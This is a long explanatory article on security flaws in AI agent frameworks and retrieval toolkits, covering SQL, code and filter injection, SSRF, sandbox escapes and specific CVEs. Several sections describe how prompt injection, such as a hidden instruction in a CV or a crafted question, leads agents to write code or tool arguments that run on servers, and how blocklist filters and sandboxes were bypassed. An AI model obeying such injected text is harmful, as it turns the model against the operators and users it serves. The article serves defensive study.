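# Security weaknesses in AI agent frameworks and retrieval-augmented generation toolkits

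## How agent frameworks and retrieval toolkits work, and the five kinds of flaw

An agent framework is a software library for building programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools. A tool might query a database, fetch a web page or run a short script. LangChain, LlamaIndex, Haystack, Spring AI and Langflow are widely used examples. All five also support retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt before it answers. The answer can then draw on a company's own files as well as the model's training.

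A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. Ordinary code has to open files and send requests, and these libraries exist mostly to supply that code, so their security record is much like that of other web software. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 published vulnerabilities in open-source software for language models and put about four-fifths of them in categories that apply to software of any kind. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Its category *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, dating from April 2026, states that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately concern weaknesses common to most software.

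Wang and colleagues divide the software around a language model into three layers. The data layer collects and indexes documents, the model layer trains and runs the models, and the application layer connects the models to users and other systems. Agent frameworks belong to the application layer, along with gateways such as LiteLLM, which give a program one interface to many models, and caches such as GPTCache, which store the answers to frequent questions. A single question can pass through all three layers.

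### One question, step by step

Suppose a shop runs an assistant for its support staff. A clerk asks it whether Ms O'Reilly's parcel has left the warehouse and if she can still return it.

The clerk's words first go into a prompt template, a text the developer wrote in advance with gaps for the question, the date and the earlier conversation. In the simplest kind of template, the program only replaces each gap with text. Some frameworks also accept templates for a full template engine such as Jinja2, which can loop, test conditions and evaluate expressions. Evaluating expressions is the powerful operation at this step because it is a limited form of running a program.

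The framework then sends the finished prompt to the model. The reply has no effect until other code reads it. In an agent, the framework checks the reply for a tool request, which consists of the name of a tool the developer registered and the arguments to pass to it.

Here the model requests an order lookup. A cautious developer writes the database query beforehand and lets the model fill in only the surname, while a more flexible design lets the model write the whole query. LangChain's developers describe retrievers (components that fetch material in response to a question) that convert plain language into SQL, the usual database query language, or Cypher, which is used for graph databases. In both designs, the database receives text from the model and runs the query with the rights of the application's own account. Other tools send web requests or execute Python code on the server, so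 the power of the operation at this step depends on which tools the developer put on the list.

To answer the second half of the question, the assistant needs the returns policy, which is on a supplier's website, so a document loader fetches it. According to Machine Learning Mastery, loaders read text files, PDFs, web pages and CSV tables, and can connect to storage systems and databases. A loader first receives an address or file name, which determines where the server sends a request or which file it opens. The content found there then goes into a parser. Many applications load their documents long before anyone asks a question, so the person who wrote a document may have no connection to the person whose question retrieves it.

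A text splitter cuts the policy into chunks, which often overlap so that a passage at the edge of one chunk keeps its context. Cutting plain text is harmless, but a splitter that follows the headings of an HTML or XML document has to parse the markup first. An XML parser can open other files and URLs that the document refers to.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. A vector store holds these lists and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. According to older LangChain documentation, the framework supports more than 50 vector stores through one standard interface. Each store has its own syntax for filters such as "only documents for this department", so each needs code to translate the standard filter into that syntax. The data arriving at this step are the question and the filter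 values, and the operation is a database query. The filter also serves as the access control when nothing else keeps one customer from seeing another's documents.

The chunks go into the prompt, next to the developer's instructions and the clerk's question, and the model writes its answer. Afterwards the application saves its state, which includes the conversation and perhaps the agent's settings or the index of documents. When it resumes, it reads the saved bytes and rebuilds program objects from them. Some formats allow the saved data to specify which objects to build and which functions to call while building them. With such a format, an outsider who can alter the saved file or cache can use it to run code.

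### Sources, sinks and an apostrophe

In security engineering, a source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, such as the clerk's question, the supplier's web page or a saved file. A sink is a sensitive operation that the data can reach, such as a query, a network request or a call that runs code. Automated scanners for this kind of flaw model how data moves through a program and look for paths from sources to sinks. Each path crosses a trust boundary, the point where data from people the operator does not control enters code that acts with the operator's rights. The vulnerabilities discussed here are paths that cross this boundary without an adequate check.

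Ms O'Reilly's surname is enough to show how such a path fails. Suppose that the order lookup builds its query by joining strings: a fixed opening, then the surname, then a closing quotation mark. The result is this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Reilly'
```

SQL uses the same character for an apostrophe and for the quotation marks around text. The database therefore reads the name "O'Reilly" as "O", tries to read "Reilly" as the next part of the command, and reports an error. Here a customer's name has accidentally changed the structure of a command, but an attacker could deliberately choose characters that turn it into a different, working command.

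A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it, and sends the surname separately:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The database fixes the command before it reads the value, so no surname can alter the command. Other remedies are weaker. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, uses the same surname to explain why checking the input is not enough. O'Reilly is a valid name and would pass the check with its apostrophe intact, while a program that strips out the apostrophe would store the wrong name. MITRE also considers lists of forbidden input to be full of loopholes.

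The underlying mistake, sending commands and data through the same channel, is much older than web databases. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces it to the telephone network, where callers could once whistle control signals down the same line that carried their voices. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. A parameterised query similarly keeps commands separate from data when a program queries a database.

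### The five classes

MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), assigns a number to each type of mistake rather than to each occurrence. Five types, or small families of types, recur in agent frameworks.

Injection is a flaw that lets data be read as part of a command, query or program. Its general category is CWE-74. SQL injection is CWE-89, which MITRE also files under CWE-943, the category for all query languages. CWE-943 therefore also covers injection into a Cypher query or a vector store's filter. Code injection is CWE-94, and command injection is CWE-77. An outsider may use an injected query to read, change or delete data. Code injection usually allows remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's server.

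In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider gets a server to send requests to addresses the outsider cannot reach. MITRE's *CWE-918* describes a server that retrieves a URL without checking that the request goes to the expected destination. The server is usually inside a firewall, so it can reach administration pages and cloud services that are closed to the public. MITRE marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI products. The sound defence is a list of permitted destinations, but a tool for reading the open web cannot have one. It has to block private addresses instead, which MITRE rates as only moderately effective and which attackers can often get around.

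An XML external entity (XXE) flaw lets an XML document make its parser fetch the contents of another file or address. XML documents can define abbreviations, called entities, and an entity's definition can be an address instead of text. MITRE's *CWE-611* explains that a parser that supports these external entities opens the address and copies what it finds into the document. The address may point to a private file on the server or to an internal machine, and in the second case the effect is close to SSRF. The standard fix is to turn off external entities, which many parsers have a setting for.

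Server-side template injection (SSTI) occurs when a template engine evaluates untrusted text as a template instead of inserting it into one. Jinja2 treats the clerk's question as plain text if it fills a gap in a template, but evaluates any expressions in the question if the program pastes it into the template before the engine reads it. The engine also evaluates any expressions in a template that the program accepts from outside. MITRE classifies this flaw as *CWE-1336*, a subtype of code injection. The recommended defence is an engine with a sandbox, a restricted mode that limits what expressions can do.

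Unsafe deserialization means turning saved data back into program objects without limiting which objects it may create. The best-known case is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickled object can define how the program should rebuild it, so an attacker can write a file that starts other programs when loaded. MITRE's *CWE-502* recommends a cryptographic signature, to show that nobody has altered the data, and a list of permitted classes. It adds that the list is not enough on its own, because researchers keep finding new ways to combine apparently harmless classes into something harmful. This weakness, too, is often found in AI products.

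MITRE's 2026 category of ordinary weaknesses in AI products includes code and command injection, SSRF, template injection and unsafe deserialization. The category omits SQL injection and XXE, although agent frameworks have had both. MITRE expects to revise it often, so the omission is probably weak evidence that these flaws are rare.

### Two routes to a sink

Ordinary input can reach any of these sinks directly. For example, a user supplies an address and the loader fetches it, or uploads an XML file and the splitter parses it. The program may call a language model before or afterwards, but the attack does not depend on it.

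The other route requires the model to take part. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of vulnerabilities triggered by a model's action, here called model-mediated flaws. It describes three ways the model can take part. The model may write something executable, such as a query or code, that a sink then runs. It may select a tool or fill in a tool's arguments. Or other code may display or parse the model's output unsafely.

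Wang and colleagues instead count a flaw as specific to language models if it arises from something characteristic of such systems, including model files and prompt templates. Under their scheme, a malicious model file that runs code when a library loads it is specific to language models. Ma and colleagues class the same flaw as conventional because exploiting it doesn't require querying the model. Their test is more useful to someone who has to repair the software, because it shows whether safeguards around the model could make any difference.

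To use the model-mediated route, an attacker needs some influence over the model's output, usually gained through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In direct prompt injection, a user types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the application retrieves, and its writer may have no access to the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. Indirect injection is a routine concern in RAG, which is designed to put other people's documents into the prompt.

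Specialists disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles ordinary injection. MITRE lists it as CWE-1427 and classes it as a subtype of command injection, according to the copy of the entry at GCVE's *CWE 1427*. David C considers the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder in the O'Reilly query. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. MITRE's editors put less weight on the difference between control and data because their catalogue describes insecure behaviour, whatever produces it. On whether a complete fix exists, David C's argument is stronger. It applies to every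 model-mediated flaw, so the dependable place to stop one is at the sink.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an old term for a program with privileges that acts for someone without them. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* attributes the flaw to forwarding a request without keeping track of its origin, so that it appears to come from the program itself. SSRF is a subtype, in which an internal machine answers a request because it comes from the web server, even though an outsider chose the address. An agent with a database tool is in the same position as that web server when a stranger's document has shaped the query. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that they can only limit what it is able to do.

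Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. They find that the model gives an attacker a way to influence a component that was already unsafe, and seldom creates the vulnerability itself. They found documented cases of this for SQL injection and template injection, but had to construct their own scenarios for SSRF and XXE. MITRE's entry does cite a published SSRF case, in which prompt injection made a framework fetch an arbitrary address. When they tried their SSRF scenarios on seven models, susceptibility varied widely. The same application can therefore be easy or hard to attack depending on which model its operator uses, which is not true of a flaw on the direct route.

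### From a bug report to an advisory

Most flaws become public after a researcher reports them privately to the maintainers, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. For AI software, the report often goes through huntr, a bug bounty platform that pays people for finding vulnerabilities in a set list of open-source projects. Of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr reports. The public record therefore depends heavily on which projects carry a bounty, and a library may have few advisories because few people have looked for flaws in it.

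If the maintainers or the platform confirm the flaw, an authorised organisation assigns it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, made up of a year and a serial number. This identifies one particular mistake in one product, whereas a CWE number identifies a type of mistake. Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) notes that configuration errors do not get CVE identifiers. For example, no CVE will be assigned when a developer gives an agent a database account with full rights, even though this may create a serious risk.

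The maintainers then release a corrected version and publish an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability and its fix and normally lists the affected versions and the first fixed one. Several public databases collect these advisories, chiefly the US National Vulnerability Database, the GitHub Advisory Database and Open Source Vulnerabilities, and their records overlap a good deal. Ma and colleagues retrieved 3,790 records from these three and found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities after removing duplicates.

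An advisory usually carries a CWE number too, but that number tends to describe the operation the attacker reached (the sink) and omit how the attacker reached it. For example, an advisory may record plain SQL injection when a model wrote the query under an attacker's influence. In November 2026, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL, listed only 29 records under prompt injection. To find out which flaws needed a model, Ma and colleagues had five researchers read the records and reconstruct each attack by hand.

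Three further measures help operators decide what to repair first. The CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10, using standard questions about whether an attacker can work over the network, whether they need an account, and how much they could read, change or disrupt. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days, which CVSS does not. The KEV catalog, maintained by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. A listing is strong evidence of attacks, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that there were none, because someone has to notice and report an attack before CISA can add the entry.

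## Running code that the model wrote: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langroid

The most direct kind of model-mediated flaw occurs when a framework immediately runs code that a model wrote. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langroid (a smaller Python framework for language-model applications) all had features that did this by design.

The developers had good reason to run code that the model wrote, because early language models often got long multiplications wrong but could write a line of Python that got them right. As Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, the framework puts the user's question into a template with instructions to write code, the model writes the code, and the framework runs it and displays the result. This also works for a table with a million rows, which won't fit in a prompt, because the model needs little more than the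 column names to write a query for it. Word problems with several steps become easier too, because Python stores the intermediate results.

Suppose the manager of the shop with the support assistant asks for the average value of the parcels returned in March. The model might write one line of code for pandas, Python's usual library for tables, and the framework would pass that line to `exec`, a Python function that runs any code it receives. The code runs with the application's permissions, so it can also read the server's files, copy the keys stored there or start other programs. Anyone who can get the model to write such code has achieved remote code execution. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics website where a cleverly worded problem leads the model to write code that encrypts a connected database.

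Liu and colleagues point out that this attack uses ordinary sentences, so the attacker needs little knowledge of computer security. Many differently worded requests can also produce the same code, so it is hard to stop the attack by screening them.

### The advisories, 2023 to 2025

LangChain's LLMMathChain answered arithmetic questions by having the model translate them into Python, which LangChain then ran with `exec`. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, covers every LangChain version through 0.0.131. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only needed to get text into the question.

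Later versions passed the model's formula to numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. But numexpr's `evaluate` function itself passed its input to Python's `eval` without cleaning it properly, as Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains. `eval` accepts only a single expression, while `exec` accepts a whole program, but an expression can call functions, so an attacker could still do nearly as much. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.245 as affected and 0.0.308 as patched, and notes that numexpr is an optional dependency.

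PALChain is named after program-aided language models, a technique in which the model writes its reasoning as a program. It also used `exec`, and the attacker again needed some influence over the question. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) appeared in July and its *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) in August. Both entries link to the same two code changes, so they probably describe the same mistake.

The company Safety, which tracks vulnerabilities in Python packages, gives 0.0.199 as the version in the original report. It adds that LangChain's developers moved PALChain to a separate package, langchain-experimental, because it needed special precautions, and removed it from the main library in version 0.0.247. Although the move did not make PALChain itself safer, a company that had installed LangChain for another purpose no longer had it on its servers, and anyone who still wanted it had to install a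 package labelled as experimental.

LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine answers questions about a table. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) states that a remote attacker could execute code through `exec` in version 0.7.13 and earlier. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-148* (2023) lists 0.7.14 as the fixed version, but OSV's *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) lists 0.9.14. GitLab's entry links to two code changes, so the later number may refer to a second attempt at the fix. An operator who relied on the earlier number could have been running a vulnerable version.

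Two flaws of this kind in Langroid were disclosed in May 2025. Its LanceDocChatAgent uses a query plan that can include a calculation on a table, and the agent passed this calculation to pandas' `eval` function. NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* gives this flaw a score of 8.1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) describes the same weakness in TableChatAgent and rates it 9.8. The scores use different versions of CVSS, so the difference between them means little. The flaws are dangerous when untrusted users can reach the agent, as in a public chatbot. Version 0.53.15 fixed both by cleaning the input by default, and the developers added warnings to the documentation. According to NVD, the cleaning was meant "to tackle the most common attack vectors", so it may not stop less common ones.

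### The LLMSmith study

Liu and colleagues had already shown how widespread the practice was. They first posted their study in September 2023 and presented it at a computer security conference in October 2024, so it describes an early generation of frameworks and models. Their tool, LLMSmith, first analyzes a framework's source code, without running it, to trace the function calls that lead from the functions application developers use to dangerous ones such as `exec`. It then searches for public applications built on the vulnerable functions, and finally tests those applications with prompts.

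The first stage produced 51 chains in 11 frameworks, and about one in seven was a false alarm. The chains averaged two to six calls, depending on the framework, so the flaws were not deeply hidden. The researchers eventually found 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. A prompt was enough to trigger 17 of the 20. The other three, including two in the visual builder Langflow, needed a malicious file or a direct request to the server. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities, and the researchers were credited with 13 CVEs, six of which had a severity score of 9.8.

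The study reports 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, but its list covers only ten. The eleventh, Auto-GPT, ran model-written code inside a container, which the researchers considered effective protection.

The researchers then tested 51 applications and broke into 17, achieving remote code execution on 16 and SQL injection on one. They could take control of the server on 14 of the 17. This success rate of one third is not an estimate for applications in general, because the researchers had sought out applications likely to run code. They succeeded 58% of the time when they could read the source code and 11% of the time when they could not.

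Of the 34 applications that withstood the tests, 13 were malfunctioning and 10 had no ability to run code. Only two had deliberately isolated the code. Some frameworks also resisted attacks partly by luck. PandasAI, for example, wraps each question in a long template about the table, and the researchers found that this text often kept the model from following the attacker's request. They could get around it with more elaborate prompts, so it is not a reliable defense.

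### Why a list of forbidden words fails

Several of the fixes still let the model write Python but added a filter to reject dangerous code. Later advisories reported gaps in these filters. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), which applies to LangChain releases before 0.0.306, reports that PALChain's filter did not prohibit a form of import, the operation that gives Python code access to other modules. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) described how attackers could bypass the improved filter by using any of eight special attributes that it did not prohibit. Version 0.0.52 of langchain-experimental closed that gap. Safety lists another incomplete fix after that, CVE-2024-38459.

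LlamaIndex had a similar problem. Liu and colleagues used a third-party library to get past its fix, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-3098* (April 2024) reported a bypass of LlamaIndex's `safe_eval` function, which had not checked its input thoroughly enough.

Langroid's filter has failed twice since 2025. The first bypass, rated 9.6 in Averlon's *CVE-2026-25481*, combined two mistakes. One check returned "false" for bad input instead of stopping with an error, and the filter left some of Python's special attributes accessible. Version 0.59.32 fixed this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (July 2026) has the maximum score of 10 and concerns agents that run with the `full_eval` option. Langroid tried to confine the code by giving `eval` an empty set of local variables. But Python makes its built-in functions available to `eval` unless the program explicitly withholds them, which Langroid didn't do. Version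 0.65.2 fixed this. Langroid's filter for database queries was also incomplete. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langroid package* includes an advisory about its list of dangerous database functions, which omitted a whole family of them.

These developers were not unusually careless, because a filter of this kind must block every way to express a dangerous operation, and Python has many. Almost everything in Python is an object with a link to its class, and through that link code can reach other classes and functions that the program has loaded. Code can start from a harmless value, such as a number, and reach a function that runs commands without using the function's usual name. Libraries add to the problem, because a library for tables may well have its own functions for opening files or evaluating text.

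Microsoft (2026) calls such lists "inherently fragile" in languages like Python. Its example is a hotel finder that its researchers built with Semantic Kernel, the company's own agent framework. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel pasted this word between quotation marks in a small Python expression and ran the expression with `eval` to select the matching records. In the terms of Ma and colleagues, the model wrote no code and only filled in a tool's argument, but the framework turned that argument into code. This is the same mistake as in the query for Ms O'Reilly's orders, and a search for hotels in L'Aquila would presumably have failed because of the apostrophe.

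The framework's developers had foreseen the danger, so before running an expression, the framework checked that it had the expected form, searched it for forbidden names and withheld Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers bypassed all three precautions. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affects versions of the Python package before 1.39.4. An attacker can exploit it only if they can inject a prompt and the agent uses the search tool with the in-memory vector store in its default configuration. For anyone unable to upgrade, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) recommends avoiding this vector store in production.

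The repaired version lists what is permitted instead of relying on a list of what is forbidden. It breaks the expression into its grammatical parts and accepts only certain kinds, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. A second list limits which functions the expression can call, and the only name it may use on its own is that of the record being tested. The developers kept a list of forbidden attributes as an extra layer. A list of permitted items is safer because an omission breaks a legitimate search and someone complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden items goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

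A restricted evaluator like this is probably the best choice for a search filter or a calculator, which need very few operations. It is harder to apply to data analysis, where users may want most of what pandas can do. The weaker method, blocking a list of disallowed inputs, is still in use. In November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026) reported a command injection flaw with a score of 8.8 in the open-source agent project ag2, and tagged it with the CWE number for an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The flaw affects versions from 0.13.2 up to the fix in 1.1.1.

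### Containers, and the ways out of them

Developers can instead run the code in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, where the code can operate almost without restriction. They then need to decide only what the container can reach, not which code is dangerous. The code can still access any data that they copy into the container.

Isolating the code has drawbacks. Auto-GPT used a separate container each time it ran code, which Liu and colleagues describe as a significant loss of efficiency. An earlier flaw, CVE-2023-37273, also let attackers escape by overwriting the file that configured the containers. The two protected applications in the study used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the user's browser. This keeps the model's code off the server, but Pyodide supports only some libraries and can be very slow to load the first time. It also moves the risk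 to the user's side, which matters little if the user is the attacker, but more if the malicious instructions came from a document that somebody else wrote.

In two cases from 2026, a framework undermined the isolation it provided. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs Python in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, with helper functions on the host (the machine running the agent) that copy files in and out. In the .NET version, the developers accidentally labelled the download function as a tool the model could call. The model could therefore choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location. According to Microsoft, an attacker could use prompt injection to plant a program on the host this way and eventually take it over. The flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affects versions of the .NET kit older than 1.71.0.

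To fix it, the developers removed the label, so that only their own code and that of application developers can call the function. They also added a check that the file ends up in a permitted directory. The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions, because it would copy any file from the host into the sandbox. Application developers have to switch on the protections for uploads. Microsoft advises treating every tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

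The other case is CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Its Code Interpreter Tool normally ran Python in a Docker container. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reports that when Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a weaker sandbox based on a list of blocked modules. The list omitted a module that lets Python call C functions, which an attacker could use to escape the sandbox (CVE-2026-2275). A related entry, CVE-2026-2287, covers CrewAI's failure to make sure that Docker was still running. An attacker needed to influence the agent through direct or indirect prompt injection, and the developer must have enabled code execution or added the tool by hand.

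CrewAI replied that its documentation mentioned the switch, but accepted that users might expect Docker's isolation to apply throughout. It first planned to add the missing module to the list and consider an option that would refuse to run code without Docker. By May 20, 2026, it had instead removed the tool and its Docker sandbox, and was directing users to external sandbox services. CrewAI says its current releases fix these flaws and the two others in the notice, which involve SSRF and reading local files. However, the notice gives no version numbers, and its solutions section still contains a warning that no complete patch is available.

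## Injection into database queries and search filters: LlamaIndex and Spring AI

An application that uses RAG has to query a document store, whereas running Python written by a model is optional. An outsider can influence that query directly, by supplying a value that the framework pastes into it, or through prompt injection if the model writes the whole query.

### Search filters as access control

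A vector store finds the chunks closest in meaning to a question. It also keeps metadata about them, such as a document's date, department or owner, and a search can filter by that metadata.

Suppose the shop with the support assistant is called Miller's, and the company that built the assistant also sells it to other shops and keeps every shop's documents in one vector store. Many shops word their returns policies alike, so a question from a clerk at Miller's will closely match all of them. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language article on vector database security, explains that similarity shows which chunk best matches a question but not whether the person asking may read it. The article recommends excluding chunks that belong to other tenants (customers or organisations whose data must stay separate) before ranking the rest. HeroDevs' *5 Spring AI CVEs Disclosed April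 27, 2026* (2026) describes filtering by tenant or user permission as common in working RAG systems.

The filter for this clerk should mean "consider only chunks whose shop label is exactly Miller's". The shop's name is data, and everything else is part of the command. If the program joins the two as text, the apostrophe causes the same problem as in the query for Ms O'Reilly's orders, and the search probably fails with an error. But an attacker who can set the name could choose text that ends the name early and adds another condition. The filter might then mean "chunks that belong to Miller's, or any chunks at all". The store would run this filter without an error and return the closest passages from any shop, and the model would use them in its answer as usual.

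The program can prevent this by escaping the value, which means marking each special character so that the database treats it as ordinary text. A parameterised query is safer because it puts a placeholder in the query text and sends the value separately. A filter also has a key, the name of the label to test (here, "shop"). Most databases don't allow a placeholder for a field name, so a developer who lets users choose the key needs a list of permitted names.

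### LlamaIndex's vector stores

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-394* (2026), several of LlamaIndex's vector store integrations had SQL injection flaws in version 0.12.21, which share the identifier CVE-2025-1793. An attacker could use them to read and write data, possibly including other users' data, depending on how a web application used the library. OSV lists every release before 0.12.28 as affected and 0.12.28 as fixed.

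OpenCVE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) gives two severity scores, 9.8 and 9.1, which differ only on whether an attacker could make the service unavailable. It estimates a less than 1% chance of exploitation within 30 days, and says the flaw is not in the KEV catalog. OpenCVE lists no fix from the vendor, but OSV lists one.

### Spring AI's filter converters

Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, lets developers write a filter once in a common notation. A component called a filter expression converter translates it into the query language of whichever vector store the application uses. This makes it easy to change stores, but Spring AI's maintainers have to follow the escaping rules of every target language. An apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL, a backtick in Cypher, and a curly bracket in Redis's search language.

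Between March and August 2026, Spring disclosed at least eleven flaws in which untrusted text could change a query. All but the last affect every release in the 1.0 and 1.1 series before the fix. The last affects only version 2.0.0.

| Disclosed | CVE | Component | Unsafe input | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 | CVE-2026-22729 | Shared converter code (JSONPath) | Filter value | High | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
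| March 17 | CVE-2026-22730 | MariaDB converter | Filter value | High | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| March 26 | CVE-2026-22738 | SimpleVectorStore | Filter key | Critical | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 |
| March 26 | CVE-2026-22743 | Neo4j converter | Filter key | High | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 |
| March 26 | CVE-2026-22744 | Redis converter | Filter value | High | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 |
| April 27 | CVE-2026-40967 | Several converters | Filter keys and values | High | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
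| April 27 | CVE-2026-40978 | Cosmos DB deletion | Document ID | High | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| April 27 | CVE-2026-40966 | Chat memory in a vector store | Conversation ID | Medium | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| May 8 | CVE-2026-41705 | Milvus deletion | Document ID | High | 1.0.7, 1.1.6 |
| June 12 | CVE-2026-47835 | Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire stores | Metadata filter | High | 1.0.9, 1.1.8 |
| August 20 | CVE-2026-59319 | Redis chat memory | Metadata value | Medium | 2.0.1 |

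The first of these flaws could have caused the loss described for Miller's. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) explains that Spring AI inserted filter values into JSONPath, a query language for JSON data, without escaping quotation marks or the symbols for "and" and "or". A user with an account could bypass rules that separated tenants, roles or documents. The mistake was in a base class, whose code other converters inherit, so it affected applications using any of several stores.

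On the same day, Spring (2026) disclosed that attackers could run any SQL command through the MariaDB converter. OSV's *CVE-2026-22730* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8. The security company SecureLayer7 reported it after using a tool that traces user input to database commands. The tool detected that the converter put quotation marks around text values but did not escape the text inside.

The most severe flaw was in SimpleVectorStore, which keeps documents in the program's memory. It evaluated filters in Spring's expression language, SpEL, whose expressions can call Java code. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) warns that an attacker could execute any code, but only if the application used this store and let users supply a filter key. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22738* lists a severity score of 9.8. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had a very similar flaw in its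 in-memory store, where the city in a hotel search became part of a Python expression. Neither store had a database to evaluate filters, and both development teams chose evaluators that could also run code.

According to Spring's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026), the Neo4j converter placed the key between backticks but removed only double quotation marks from it, so a backtick in the key could end the name early. Spring's advisory is titled as server-side request forgery, although its text describes Cypher injection. Snyk (2026) adds that an attacker could reach internal resources, which probably explains the title. OSV's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026) lists a score of 7.5, and OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation by late October.

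Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026) describes a simpler omission, in which the converter inserted the value without any escaping. AhnLab's *Spring Product Security Update Advisory* notes that the releases that fixed these March 26 flaws also fixed an unrelated SSRF flaw.

Spring acknowledged a wider problem in *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), which says that keys and values were "not properly escaped" in several converters. It affects applications that pass user input into a filter, and HeroDevs gives it a severity score of 8.6. The advisory does not name the converters, but *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026), from the security company Tenable, has the same date and fixed versions and names the stores for PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase. Tenable had reported the problem on March 31, two weeks after Spring published its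 JSONPath fix.

Tenable's account shows why escaping is easy to get wrong even when a programmer remembers to do it. The PostgreSQL store puts a JSONPath filter inside an SQL command, so each value must be escaped for both languages. The converter escaped values only for JSON, where an apostrophe is an ordinary character, but in SQL an apostrophe ends the string. The converter did not escape keys at all. An attacker could read other tenants' data or delete any rows. Developers who used Spring's own filter builder were also exposed because the mistake was in the code that turned the finished filter into a query.

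As with filters, Spring AI did not escape document IDs when it built queries to delete documents. HeroDevs rates this flaw 8.8 in the Cosmos DB store and notes that applications are safe if they assign the IDs themselves and never accept them from users. Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) covers the same flaw in the Milvus store, where it could let an attacker destroy data.

Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) warns that an attacker who can choose the conversation ID could read other users' chats, including any passwords in them. HeroDevs gives the flaw a severity score of only 5.9, because an attacker would need some knowledge of how the application stores its chats.

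The April fix did not cover every store. In June, Spring's *CVE-2026-47835* (2026) reported that special characters could make three more stores run arbitrary queries. In August, Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026) reported the same mistake in the new 2.0 series. Three functions in one Redis component escaped their input, but a fourth, which searches by metadata, did not. If an application passed user input to that function, an attacker could retrieve every stored conversation.

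The main weakness of escaping as a defence is that a programmer has to remember it, and choose the right rules, at every place where the code builds a query. One omission is enough to allow injection, and tests won't reveal it unless they include special characters. Sending values separately from the query, wherever the database allows it, would leave fewer places where a programmer could forget to escape them. Tzolov (2026), in *Spring AI 2.0.1 Available Now*, announced that the Redis function now escapes metadata values. The same release corrected how the Milvus converter groups conditions. Spring did not present that as a security fix, but a filter that groups "and" and "or" wrongly can also admit documents that it should exclude.

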